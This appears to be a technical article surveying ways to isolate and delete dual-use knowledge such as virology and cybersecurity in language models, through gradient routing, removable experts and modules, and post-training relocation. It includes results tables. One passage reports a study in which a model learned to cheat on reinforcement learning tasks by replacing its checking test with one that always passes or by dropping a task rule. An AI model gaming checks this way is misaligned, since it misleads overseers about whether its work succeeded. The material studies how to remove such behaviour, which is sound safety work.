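| | Start | Ordinary training | SGTM | Masked activation gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
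| p (branch) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| u₁ (retained) | 2 | 2.05 | 2 | 2 |
| v₁ (retained) | 1 | 1.10 | 1 | 1.10 |
| u₂ (branch) | 1 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| v₂ (branch) | 1 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Output with the branch removed | 2 | 2.26 | 2 | 2.20 |

SGTM computes all five gradients and then discards the two that belong to the retained neuron. Without its branch, the network still outputs 2, as it did before it was trained on the forget data.

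Masking the activation gradient stops backpropagation at the output of the retained neuron. This protects u₁, which comes before that point, but not v₁, which comes after it. Training on the forget data therefore changes v₁, and the answer without the branch rises to 2.2. The mask also blocks the part of the gradient that should reach p through the retained neuron. The gradient for p shrinks from −3 to −1, so p moves only a third as far as it should. In a real network, every layer before the mask receives a gradient distorted in this way, which makes training less efficient.

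On confidently labelled retain data, SGTM would treat p, u₂ and v₂ as zero and change only u₁ and v₁.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Shilov and colleagues trained their 254-million-parameter model on the 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's own classifier scores each article on 64 topics, and they assigned each article its highest-scoring topic. Biology made up 3.7% of the tokens and served as the forget data. They treated a random 10% of the remaining articles as confidently labelled retain data and the other 90% as unlabelled.

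Labels for whole articles are imprecise, because an article on medicine or chemistry can contain a lot of biology. The researchers therefore compared SGTM with two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed only the biology articles, while the strict filter also removed those on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. They trained all models for the same number of steps and averaged the results over three runs.

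The results below are compute penalties, roughly 1 minus the compute ratio, so a negative value means the model did better than one trained on the unfiltered data.

| | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM, branch removed | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |

SGTM removed slightly more biology knowledge than the strict filter and kept much more knowledge of neighbouring subjects. Shilov and colleagues found much the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with "Military and Warfare" as the forget data.

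The 99% penalty is a little less certain than it looks, because it lies just outside the range of the researchers' fitted curve. The smallest of the four models used to fit the curve used about 1.8% as much compute as the largest.

The figure for general knowledge also needs some care. Shilov and colleagues give it as 5% in their results and 6% in their introduction, which makes little practical difference. The choice of baseline matters more, because both filtered models beat the unfiltered one by using the training steps saved on biology for other text. Compared with the weak filter, SGTM's general knowledge corresponds to about 14% less compute (0.95 against 1.10).

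A developer who had only this table might well choose the weak filter, which removed 95% by this measure and did better on everything else. Shilov and colleagues concede that their results could make filtering look practical, but argue that much larger models learn more from each example, so the few examples that slip past a filter could do more harm. They also compared the models at equal general performance, by taking the filtered models from earlier in training, and found that SGTM had the higher loss on biology. SGTM also held up about as well as strict filtering when they retrained the models on biology.

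### What strict separation costs

Even before the cut, the SGTM model was weak at biology. Its penalty on the subject was 85%, meaning it had learned biology only about as well as the unfiltered model did with 15% of the compute. Articles labelled as biology could change only 1.7% of the weights. Most of the 99% penalty after the cut therefore comes from biology the model never learned, and the rest comes from the deletion. That is fine for a developer who only wants a model without biology, but not for one who also wants to offer the full model to trusted users.

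Shilov and colleagues got better results with a looser separation, in which the branch had 256 neurons per block and biology articles could also change the token vectors and the output weights of all MLP neurons. Before the cut, the penalty on biology was 30%, and the model was about as good as the unfiltered one on other subjects. After the cut, the penalty on biology was 88%, somewhat below the weak filter's 95%.

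*Memorization Sinks* (2025) reports a similar drop in performance in work on a different problem, keeping a model from memorising texts repeated in its training data. Repeated texts could change only one group of MLP neurons, and all other texts could change only the remaining neurons. The resulting model was worse than an ordinary one even with all its neurons in place, and the researchers concluded that some neurons must learn from all the texts. SGTM is less strict because the unlabelled text can change any weight.

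More sharing does not always give a better result, however. Shilov and colleagues tested a version close to the design that *Memorization Sinks* proposes, with shared attention heads and shared MLP output weights. It did better on retained subjects than standard SGTM, but at equal performance on those subjects it had forgotten less biology than SGTM or either filter. The original gradient routing did much worse in another way, ending training with losses about as high as the weak filter's were 20% of the way through. It masks activations and also leaves some layers unmasked, so the toy example explains only part of that gap.

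### Larger models and other targets

The Wikipedia model is tiny by current standards, and encyclopedia biology is a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Biology makes up almost 4% of the tokens, probably a far larger share than dangerous material would in real training data. The experiment measured only loss, so it shows that the cut model predicts biology articles badly, but not that it would fail to help someone with a practical laboratory task.

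Later work has addressed model size. Roland and colleagues used gradient routing to train GRAM models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As of July 2026, Anthropic had not tested GRAM at the scale of its leading models, and the evaluations still relied on predicting text. Jin and colleagues apply selective gradient masking to mixture-of-experts models that are already trained. They add new experts and let hazardous text change only those experts and the router.

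Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied routing to a behaviour instead of a body of knowledge. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts at a task, and models sometimes learn to collect the reward by cheating. In one task, an 8-billion-parameter model had to combine given numbers to make a target number, and it returned both its answer and the test that checked it. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, or by removing the rule that each number may be used only once. An automatic monitor could detect only the replaced tests.

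Ward and colleagues added two groups of neurons to every MLP and froze the original model. Training on attempts that the monitor flagged could change only the group meant for cheating, while training on all other attempts could change both. They also trained the model on a separate programming task with no way to cheat, keeping the cheating group switched off, much as SGTM does on retain data.

Before the cut, the trained model replaced the test in up to 38% of its attempts. After the researchers removed the cheating group, the model hardly cheated at all, and it solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. When they added and deleted the same neurons without routing, the model still cheated in about 22% of attempts. Penalising the flagged attempts stopped the model from replacing tests, but it learned to remove the rule instead and did so in about 26% of attempts.

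They also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on recorded coding sessions, some of which contained cheating. After the cut, it never cheated, even when prompts encouraged it to, and it solved as many problems as a model trained on perfectly filtered sessions. Routing can therefore work in models far larger than the Wikipedia one. But in these experiments the models learned most of the cheating late, during a short period of extra training when only the added neurons could change. A model would instead learn virology throughout pretraining, mixed with the biology that the developer wants to keep.

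## Building a model with modules that can be switched off one by one

SGTM gives a developer one branch to delete. A developer who wants to offer virology capabilities to one group of users, cybersecurity capabilities to another and neither to the public needs several branches that switch on and off independently. The model also has to be good at a subject while that subject's branch is on. Strict SGTM failed at this because training on biology articles could change too few of the model's weights.

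### One expert per domain

In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) replaced every MLP in a transformer with eight parallel MLPs, called experts, one for each of eight sources of text such as medical papers, court opinions and product reviews. During training, each document went only through the experts for its source. To remove a source, they switched off its experts and let the others handle text from that source.

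In Gururangan and colleagues' smallest model, switching off the medical expert raised the loss on medical papers from 2.52 to 2.92. A model trained without medical papers had a loss of 3.09, so the first model kept some medical knowledge after the expert was switched off. Removal was also incomplete for five of the other seven sources. Because the attention heads and token embeddings were trained on every source, the researchers warn that removing an expert cannot guarantee complete forgetting.

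In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) do offer a guarantee, which they get by freezing everything except the parts each data owner trains. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on public web text and simulated seven owners of private data, such as news archives and Reddit posts. Each owner copied the public model's MLPs and trained the copy, plus its row of the router, on 50 billion tokens of private text. The frozen MLPs and attention heads ran alongside the copy during training, so the copy learned to work with them. The combined model has 37 billion parameters.

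Deleting an owner's expert removes everything the model learned from that owner's data, because no other weight changed in response to that data. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and hardly changed on unrelated tasks. But the guarantee covers only what the model learned from those documents, so if the public web text also covers virology, deleting an expert trained on virology data won't remove what the public weights learned about it.

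Both designs depend on labels that divide the training text into domains. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) uses only the boundaries between documents. Its mixture-of-experts model has 14 billion parameters and sends each token to 8 of 128 experts per layer. During training, the router picks a pool of experts for each document and sends the document's tokens only to experts in that pool. Since a document usually stays on one subject, the experts come to specialise in subjects like maths or code.

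When Wang and colleagues kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject, accuracy on that subject fell by about 1 percentage point, compared with about 10 in an ordinary mixture-of-experts model. This shows that a small group of experts is enough for a subject. Wang and colleagues did not test whether deleting that group would remove the subject from the rest of the model.

Separate experts also need a lot of text. The smallest source in DEMix had about 700 million words, while the virology collection that Roland and colleagues used for GRAM has about 40 million tokens. A DEMix expert would have to learn both ordinary grammar and virology from those 40 million tokens. When Roland and colleagues trained DEMix on their children's stories, it reached a compute ratio of only 0.18 on the small topics it was supposed to keep. They attribute this to the lack of a shared core. That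 explanation fits the small topics better than the general stories, where DEMix scored 0.25 even though the expert for them could learn from 44 of the 48 topics.

### How GRAM trains its core and modules

In GRAM, every MLP layer adds the output of a large core to the outputs of whichever small modules are switched on. The model that Roland and colleagues trained on dual-use text has four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. Lisp is a fairly rare programming language that stands in for specialised code, such as a company's private software. Each module can be on or off, so a single training run produces 2⁴ = 16 capability profiles.

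In an ICML 2026 abstract, Roland and colleagues called the method a gradient-routed mixture-of-experts, but it has no learned router. The label on the text determines which modules run during training, and the operator chooses which ones run afterwards.

Each training batch contains either general text or text from one domain. In the 800-million-parameter model, the batches worked like this:

| Training batch | Active in the forward pass | Weights that change |
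|---|---|---|
| Virology, half of the time | Core and virology module | Core and virology module |
| Virology, otherwise | Core and virology module | Virology module only |
| General text, 80% of the time | Core | Core |
| General text, otherwise | Core and one random module | Core and that module |

The other three domains follow the same pattern as virology. The core consists of all weights outside the modules, including the attention heads and token embeddings. The core and each module have separate optimisers, which turn gradients into weight changes. Common optimisers keep a running average of past gradients, so a shared one could keep changing weights that were supposed to stay fixed.

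### What the three settings trade off

The auxiliary factor sets how often training draws on a domain. In the 800-million-parameter model, it was 3 for most domains and 4 for Lisp, with fewer general batches to keep the total compute the same. A higher factor trains a module more on its domain, but it also exposes the core to more of that domain's data.

The auxiliary spread is the probability that a batch from a removable domain also updates the core. Roland and colleagues varied it from 0 to 1 in the children's stories model, with the following compute ratios:

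| Auxiliary spread | General stories | Retained topics | Removed topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 |

Letting the core learn from alien stories makes the full model better at them, but the core keeps part of what it learned after the alien module is removed. Even at a spread of 1, where every alien story updated the core, there was a clear gap between retained and removed topics. This is probably because the alien module was active during those updates and supplied part of the prediction, leaving the core with less error to correct.

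Core robustness is the probability that a random module is active during a general batch. At 0, the modules get no training on general stories, and switching one on hurt the model's performance on them, lowering the compute ratio from 0.98 to 0.87. At settings between 0.4 and 0.8, the ratio was about 0.93 whether all modules were off or one was on. At 1, the core never runs alone during training, and its ratio without modules fell to 0.79. Raising core robustness also made the modules less specialised, lowering the ratio on retained topics from 1.05 to 0.92.

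With a spread of 0.5, the core of the 800-million-parameter model still learns from half of the dual-use batches. An auxiliary factor of 3 means training covers the 40 million tokens of virology about three times, or 120 million tokens in total, and about 60 million of those update the core. If the choice is random and independent on each pass, only about one passage in eight never updates the core.

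Isolation in GRAM is therefore a matter of degree. FlexOlmo's guarantee does not apply, so measurement is the only way to find out how much virology the core has learned.

### Removing topics from children's stories

The first test used two million synthetic stories, each labelled with one of 48 topics. Roland and colleagues made the first four topics in alphabetical order removable and treated the other 44 as general. The model had 26 million parameters. Its core had 1,856 neurons per layer and each module 192, so the core and one module together were as wide as the baseline's MLP.

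The experiment compared five profiles, one with all modules off and four with a single module on, against five models trained on filtered data. The table gives compute ratios averaged over three training runs.

| | General stories | Retained topics | Removed topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
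| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

GRAM's scores were within about 0.02 of filtering's in every column. It scored 0.77 on removed topics, about the same as a model that has never seen them.

The separation also held in an experiment with more modules, which raised the number of removable topics from 4 to 20 but kept their combined share of the training text at 20%. The ratio stayed around 0.88 on general stories and around 0.9 on retained topics. On removed topics it was between 0.65 and 0.74, rising slightly as more topics shared the same amount of text.

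### Four dual-use domains

Story topics are a weak test because they involve little specialised knowledge. Roland and colleagues next trained 800-million-parameter models on about 16 billion tokens of general text and 40 million tokens from each of the four domains. The virology papers came from Europe PMC, a library of life-science research, and some of the nuclear physics papers came from a US Department of Energy repository. Each domain made up 0.25% of the training text, compared with 3.7% for biology in the Wikipedia experiment with SGTM.

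The general text was mostly educational web pages and code, but it included 160 million tokens of ordinary scientific papers, prepared in the same way as most of the dual-use papers. Without the ordinary papers, a virology module could have lowered the loss just by learning what a paper's headings and citations look like.

Averaged over the five profiles, GRAM came close to the filtered models on general text and on removed domains, while using a fifth of their total training compute. Roland and colleagues report that it did better than filtering on retained domains. They suggest that training on one field helps with the others, and a filtered model that keeps virology is never trained on the nuclear physics or cybersecurity papers. Going over each domain three or four times may also have contributed. GRAM resisted finetuning about as well as filtering, and it removed more than filtering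 when half of the labels were missing.

Roland and colleagues checked which words in a few sentences had higher loss after a cut. In a sentence about how the herpes virus HSV-1 lies dormant, removing the virology module mainly raised the loss on words like "latency", "expression" and "viral", and barely changed it on ordinary words. This is a good sign that the cut was selective, but MaxEnt produced the same pattern, so the pattern can't be used to tell removal from suppression.

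An operator can also run a module at partial strength by setting its switch to a number between 0 and 1. As the researchers turned up the virology module, the compute ratio on virology rose steadily to about 0.98, while the ratio on general text stayed near 1. A developer could use this to grant partial access to a subject. It is hard to say what someone could do with a half-strength virology module, because the experiment measured only how well the model predicts text.

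### Adapters on a filtered model

LoRA adapters are a simpler kind of removable branch. Roland and colleagues trained one for each domain on top of a frozen, filtered model, mixing in general text so that the adapter would not harm the model's other abilities. Each adapter had about as many parameters as a GRAM module and modified only the MLPs. Because the base model never learned from the dual-use text, deleting an adapter gives the same kind of guarantee as deleting a FlexOlmo expert.

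In the 800-million-parameter experiment, the adapters performed about as well as GRAM when at most one branch was switched on. In the children's stories, the adapters had a lower ratio than GRAM on both removed topics (0.69 against 0.77) and general stories (0.84 against 0.94). Both methods had the same compute budget, so compute spent training the adapters was not available for the base model. Some of the adapters' lower ratio on removed topics therefore came from a weaker base model rather than more thorough removal.

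The conditions favoured adapters because each domain was small and the extra training was short. Earlier research found that adapters can fall behind ordinary training when there is more to learn. Roland and colleagues also tried training a full copy of the base model for each domain. This worked well, but a company would have to run five separate models.

The two methods differed more clearly when all four branches were on at once. GRAM's ratio on virology was the same as with only the virology module on, whereas the adapters got worse in every category. GRAM's result was surprising because its training never activates more than one module at a time.

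Roland and colleagues do not have a clear explanation, but the adapters may duplicate one another. Each learns separately to adjust the same base model to technical papers, so adding three of them could apply a similar adjustment three times. GRAM's core learns from half of the dual-use batches, so it could learn what the fields have in common and leave less for the modules to duplicate.

The published results for this model cover six of the 16 profiles: no modules, each module alone, and all four together. The other ten have two or three modules on. They will probably work too, since the profile with all four modules does, but this is an inference.

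### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

To test whether the method works in larger models, Roland and colleagues repeated the dual-use experiment at seven sizes between 50 million and 5 billion parameters. The general text grew from about 1 billion to 99 billion tokens, or roughly 20 per parameter, which is close to the most efficient ratio for a fixed amount of compute. The combined text from the four domains was always 1% of the size of the general text. At each model size, they compared GRAM and LoRA adapters with a model trained only on general text and virology.

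All three kept general text and virology near the baseline. On the three removed domains, the compute ratio fell as the models grew, and both GRAM and the adapters had ratios close to filtering's. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model improves on any subject mainly by learning general language, which a filtered model learns too. A larger baseline, they suggest, has already learned most of that and gains more from subject-specific knowledge.

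Roland and colleagues point out that larger cut models are still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones in absolute terms. The compute ratio falls with size because the larger cut models are further behind full models of the same size. For a developer worried about whether a model could help with an attack, absolute ability matters more.

GRAM's score on retained virology at 5 billion parameters is also odd, because it is well above the trend. The researchers attribute this to a change in how they combined batches. Large training runs add up the gradients from many small batches before each weight update. At the smaller sizes, all the small batches in one GRAM update followed the same row of the earlier table. At 5 billion parameters, an update combined different kinds of batch, and the code kept their gradients separate so that each module still learned only from its own batches.

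In one comparison at 200 million parameters, mixing the batches raised GRAM's ratio on retained domains from 0.75 to 1.11 and left its ratio on removed domains at about 0.7. Much of the problem was not specific to GRAM, since an ordinary baseline without mixed batches also scored only 0.76 on the retained domains.

Roland and colleagues raised the auxiliary factor at the smaller sizes to make up for the weaker procedure, and they did not lower it at 5 billion parameters. They think GRAM would match filtering at that size with better settings, and their graph shows the value they expect as a dotted line.

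The two largest models, with 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, had only one training run each, compared with three for the other sizes. The claim that removal improves with scale therefore depends most on the sizes with the least evidence. Nobody yet knows how well the separation would survive instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

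### A mask for every article

GRAM's modules suit a small number of broad subjects. If a newspaper wants one article removed, the model must already have a module for that article, and Wikipedia alone has about six million articles. NULLs (natively unlearnable large language models), a design by Ghosal and colleagues, address this by letting articles share neurons.

The idea comes from *Memorization Sinks*. Confining repeated texts to their own neurons weakened the full model. It also unexpectedly made the remaining neurons depend on the confined ones, which contributed to the output while the remaining neurons trained. Deleting the confined neurons then hurt performance on ordinary text, and the harm was greater the longer the model had trained.

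The alternative was to train a shared group of neurons on every text and give each text a fixed random selection of neurons from a second pool, called sinks. If only one text contains a detail, the shared neurons learn a little of it each time that text comes up, but updates from the other texts then disturb what they learned. The text's sinks are active for far fewer other texts, so the detail lasts longer there. Once the sinks can predict the detail, the shared neurons have little error left to correct.

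In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between stories the model had seen repeatedly and stories it had never seen. However, much of the memorised text remained.

NULLs ties the selection to the source of the text, so that an operator can later address one source at a time. In the Wikipedia model, which has 1 billion parameters, each layer has 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks. An article's title is the starting value for a pseudo-random number generator, which picks 100 of the sinks. The same title always gives the same 100, so nobody has to store six million masks. The layer multiplies each neuron's output by the mask, which is 1 for the shared neurons and the chosen sinks and 0 for the rest:

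layer output = W · (neuron outputs × mask for this title)

where W holds the neurons' output weights. Nothing stops an article from changing the shared neurons, which makes NULLs resemble GRAM with an auxiliary spread of 1.

The finished model finds the article that most resembles the prompt and applies that article's mask. To unlearn an article, the operator blocks its mask, and the model uses the mask of the next-closest article instead.

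### Comparing a blocked mask with retraining

Ghosal and colleagues trained the model on Wikipedia seven times over, then had GPT-5 turn factual sentences into fill-in-the-blank questions with plausible wrong answers. They scored the model by its truth ratio:

truth ratio = p(right answer) / average p(wrong answer)

Here p is the answer's probability raised to the power 1/n, where n is the number of tokens in the answer, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage. If a right answer of two tokens has a probability of 0.16, then p is √0.16 = 0.4. If the wrong answers have an average p of 0.1, the truth ratio is 4. Ghosal and colleagues count a fact as known if the ratio is above 1.

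They sampled 200 facts that appear in several articles and 200 that appear in only one. Blocking an article's mask hardly affected the shared facts, but most of the facts found only in that article dropped to a ratio near zero. Gradient ascent and another post-hoc method damaged both kinds at similar rates.

Some article-specific facts survived the block. To find out why, Ghosal and colleagues compared the model with one retrained without the target articles. They sorted the article-specific facts by whether the retrained model could still answer questions about them, for instance by inference from a related article. The NULLs model lost the facts that the retrained model got wrong and kept the ones it got right. The sorting determines the retrained model's results but does not guarantee that the NULLs model would match them.

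The masks did not seem to reduce general ability. NULLs averaged 56.0% on four standard tests and an ordinary model of the same size averaged 55.5%, a difference within the margin of error. In smaller trials on a quarter of Wikipedia, giving each article 250 sinks instead of 50 raised the average truth ratio from about 1 to 5.8 with the right mask on, but made no consistent difference with the mask blocked. More overlap between the masks left slightly more article-specific knowledge in the shared neurons.

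Ghosal and colleagues also tested sources larger than an article. They sorted web text into 5,000 clusters by meaning and added the seven Harry Potter books as one more source. With the books' mask blocked, the model's loss on the books matched that of a model that had never seen them, and it learned them no faster than that model when finetuned. Given the first sentence of the series, the model wrote about Hogwarts with the mask on and about a city council with it blocked.

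Whether dual-use knowledge can be removed depends on what counts as a source. If each article is its own source, a fact that many virology articles repeat ends up in the shared neurons and stays there even if all of those articles' masks are blocked. To remove virology as a subject, a developer has to label virology texts as one source before training, much as GRAM does. Ghosal and colleagues leave open how to handle a removal request that does not match the sources chosen in advance.

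### Blocking an article and deleting it

Since each article uses 100 of the 8,000 sinks in a layer, two articles share on average

100 × 100 / 8,000 = 1.25 sinks per layer

The masks are therefore almost separate. But a single sink is far from private. With six million articles, each sink serves

6,000,000 × 100 / 8,000 = 75,000 articles

What distinguishes an article is its combination of sinks, and this makes blocking its mask very different from deleting its sinks.

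Blocking the mask changes no weights and removes no knowledge of other articles, so an operator can block as many masks as necessary. But the article's knowledge is still in the model. Anyone who has the weights and the code can regenerate the mask from the title and switch it back on.

For permanent removal, which a developer needs before publishing the weights, Ghosal and colleagues suggest zeroing the article's sinks. Every other article then loses an average of 1.25 of its own 100 sinks in each layer. The harm from one deletion is probably small, but it accumulates. After n deletions of unrelated articles, the share of the pool that remains is about

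(1 − 100/8,000)ⁿ

Half of the sinks would be gone after 55 deletions and 90% after 183. Articles that nobody asked to remove would lose the same share of their sinks, and presumably much of the knowledge stored there. Ghosal and colleagues tested only blocked masks, so the model's actual loss is unknown.

A pool ten times as large would allow about ten times as many deletions, but the model would need many more parameters. If there are only a few broad sources, a developer can avoid the problem by giving each source its own neurons, as GRAM does. Permanently deleting GRAM's virology module leaves every neuron of the cybersecurity module in place.

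## Moving knowledge into removable experts after training

Gradient routing controls where a model stores knowledge of a subject while the model is first learning it. It can't do this for a finished model, because ordinary pretraining has already spread hazardous knowledge through weights that the model also uses for other things. Ward and colleagues added removable neurons to a finished model, but they froze the original weights, so deleting the neurons could only remove what the model had learned after they were added. To remove older knowledge by cutting out a branch, a developer first has to make the model depend on the branch for that knowledge.

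### Where a finished model keeps what it knows

Post-hoc unlearning can change a model's answers without changing the weights that store the knowledge. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LACUNA* by choosing which weights would store the knowledge. They trained models of 1 and 7 billion parameters on details of invented people, such as email addresses, and restricted training on each group of people to its own random 5% of the weights. After unlearning, they measured how well the edits singled out the weights that held the details, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

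In the smaller model, the strongest ordinary method suppressed the email addresses almost as well as a method given the locations of the weights that stored them. But it scored only 0.515 for location, against 0.915 for the other method. More addresses also came back when the researchers finetuned the model on other people's details.

Experts in mixture-of-experts models seldom correspond to subjects, but knowledge of a subject is still somewhat concentrated in particular neurons. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) scored the neurons of six such models by how much each contributed to its layer's output on texts from fields like medicine, maths and code. Two samples from the same field had 58–74% of their top neurons in common, compared with 15–24% for samples from different fields.

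One of the six was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 256 experts per layer. For a typical field, about 35 of them held 83% of the neurons that ranked highly for that field alone, but these experts also held neurons for other fields.

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, found that the experts a model uses most for hazardous text are often much less active on ordinary text, so a developer could at least start with those experts.

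### Redirecting bad training images into new neurons

*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) uses a new branch to remove the effects of corrupted training images from image classifiers that have already been trained. In one case, an attacker has put a small mark on some training images and given them all the same label, so the classifier learns to give that label to any image with the mark.

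REM first adds neurons with random weights to the classifier. It then applies an unlearning method to the original neurons until they stop reproducing the corrupted labels, which also lowers the classifier's normal accuracy. To restore accuracy, it trains the enlarged network on all the images while continuing to apply the unlearning method to the original neurons. Each image activates every original neuron and a fixed random selection of the new ones, but the known corrupted images all share one selection, so those neurons learn the corruption. Finally, REM deletes the new neurons.

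The unlearning has to start before the repair. A trained classifier already has neurons that respond to the attacker's mark, and Schoepf and colleagues argue that with further training it would keep using them instead of learning the same response again in the new ones.

In a test where the researchers knew about half of the marked images, the original neurons gave the attacker's label to 99% of the marked images before REM and to about 10% afterwards, which is chance for ten classes. On average across three kinds of corruption and ten levels of knowledge about which images were bad, REM classified 81% of the corrupted images and 91% of clean images correctly, compared with 65% and 88% for the best of the other unlearning methods on the same network.

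However, a wrong label on an image has few connections to anything else the classifier has learned, so it should be easier to move than a subject like virology.

### Copying the experts that hazardous text uses

REX (Relocating into Removable Experts), which Jin and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory published in October 2026, tries to move hazardous knowledge in trained mixture-of-experts language models into a removable branch. The branch starts with copies of experts that already handle the subject, whereas REM's starts with random weights.

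To choose the experts, Jin and colleagues run hazardous and general text through the model and count how often the router picks each one. Expert i gets the score

Δᵢ = fᵢ(hazardous text) − fᵢ(general text)

where f is how often the router picks the expert on that kind of text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the router picks one expert for 40% of hazardous tokens and 38% of general tokens, and another for 20% and 3%. The first has a score of 2 percentage points and probably handles something common to all text. The second has a score of 17 points, so REX prefers it, even though it is less active on hazardous text.

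In each layer, Jin and colleagues copy the eight experts with the highest scores, along with their router rows, which brings Qwen3.5 to 264 experts per layer. They keep the originals but scale them down by a fixed factor, 0.5 for biology in Qwen3.5. At full strength, the originals would compete with their copies for hazardous text. Setting them to zero would severely damage the model's general ability.

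At this stage, the copies and the weakened originals contain the same knowledge. Training then has to make the model use the copies for hazardous text and work without them on all other text.

### Training the router to use the copies

REX trains on two kinds of text, with different rules for each:

| Training text | Experts the router can pick | Weights that may change |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | All, including the copies | Copies and router |
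| General | All except the copies | Other experts and router |

REX's limits on which weights may change come from the gradient masking that Shilov and colleagues used in pretraining. On general text, REX prevents the router from selecting the copies by setting their scores to −∞ before it picks the top eight experts. All other weights stay frozen, including the attention heads, the token embeddings and each layer's shared expert. Jin and colleagues expect the hazardous knowledge in the original experts to fade because these experts now train only on general text.

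In four of the six experiments, including both with Qwen3.5, the copies' learning rate was zero, so training on hazardous text could change only the router. This training changed how much the model relied on the copies, but it moved no knowledge into them because they already had whatever knowledge the originals had.

In REX, unlike in the GRAM design of Roland and colleagues, the router chooses the branch. It has no labels after training, so it must detect hazardous text itself. Two extra losses train it to do this.

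The mass loss controls how much of the routing weight goes to the copies. Let z be the copies' average share of this weight, calculated before the −∞ rule applies. With the settings for Qwen3.5, the loss is

on hazardous text: 6 × max(0, 0.75 − z)

on general text: max(0, z − 0.02)

A penalty applies when the router gives the copies less than 75% of the weight on hazardous text or more than 2% on general text. If it gives them 60% on a hazardous batch, the penalty is 6 × 0.15 = 0.9.

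A small share of the weight does not keep a copy from running, because any expert whose score is among the top eight runs. The rank loss therefore looks at the order of the scores. For each general token, let s₈ be the eighth-highest score among the original experts and h the highest score among the copies:

rank loss = average of max(0, 0.1 − (s₈ − h))

This loss is zero only if the best copy scores at least 0.1 below the last original expert to be picked. If s₈ is 2.00 and h is 1.95, the copy is 0.05 below the cut-off, which is 0.05 short of the margin, so the loss is 0.05. The margin matters because the −∞ rule applies only during this training, and afterwards only the copies' low scores keep them from being picked.

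The full objective is

total loss = loss on next-token prediction + mass loss + 30 × rank loss

For biology in Qwen3.5, this stage used 164 million tokens of hazardous text and 109 million tokens of general text. Across the three models, the copies' share of the routing weight on hazardous biology text rose from 17–27% to 65–76%. For cybersecurity, where there was far less text to train on, it rose from 15–22% to only 35–47%. In the worst case, the copies still received 20% of the weight on general text, ten times the intended limit.

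### Cutting and cleaning up

Jin and colleagues then delete the copies and their router rows. They acknowledge that some hazardous knowledge remains in the original experts and in the weights they froze, so they follow the cut with a cleanup based on RMU. It minimises

average of ‖φ − c·u‖² over hazardous tokens + α × average of ‖φ − φ₀‖² over general tokens

Here φ is the model's internal vector for a token at one chosen layer, φ₀ is the same vector before the cleanup, and u is a fixed random direction. The constant c sets how far the first term pushes the vectors of hazardous tokens along u, and α sets how strongly the second term keeps the vectors of general tokens near their original values. In Qwen3.5, which has 40 layers, the chosen layer is layer 9, and the cleanup changes only the experts in layers 7 to 9, including the shared ones.

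### Results on three base models

Jin and colleagues tested REX on Qwen3.5, Intern-S2 and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, and compared it with nine post-hoc unlearning methods trained on the same data. They called a method unusable if it reduced any of four general test scores to less than half of the original. In cybersecurity, five of the nine methods were unusable on all three models.

The table shows accuracy in percent. The baseline in each case is the usable method with the lowest WMDP score, which is RMU, gradient difference (GD) or PDU. GD combines gradient ascent on hazardous text with ordinary training on general text. PDU flattens the model's predictions on hazardous text while limiting its loss on general text.

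| | WMDP, original | WMDP, REX | WMDP, best baseline | MMLU, original | MMLU, REX | MMLU, same baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Qwen3.5 | 83.2 | 32.4 | 44.1 (RMU) | 82.4 | 77.2 | 82.4 |
| Biology, Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 29.6 | 37.4 (RMU) | 85.0 | 81.0 | 84.3 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | 78.9 | 33.6 | 28.6 (GD) | 74.3 | 68.7 | 70.7 |
| Cybersecurity, Qwen3.5 | 57.6 | 28.2 | 27.5 (RMU) | 82.4 | 80.7 | 81.8 |
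| Cybersecurity, Intern-S2 | 58.9 | 26.3 | 27.8 (PDU) | 85.0 | 84.1 | 84.7 |
| Cybersecurity, Gemma 4 | 50.8 | 29.4 | 25.1 (PDU) | 74.3 | 71.9 | 73.7 |

REX had the lowest WMDP score in three of the six cases and was at most 5 points above the best baseline in the others. No baseline was this consistent. But REX had a lower MMLU score than the best baseline in every case, although in biology most of the loss was in neighbouring subjects.

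Jin and colleagues write that cutting the experts out of Qwen3.5 changes its MMLU score by less than 3 points. That figure compares the final model with and without those experts. Compared with the original model, the score fell by 5.2 points. The largest side effect was in Gemma 4, where removing cybersecurity lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, from 71.4% to 53.6%. PDU kept it at 69.8%.

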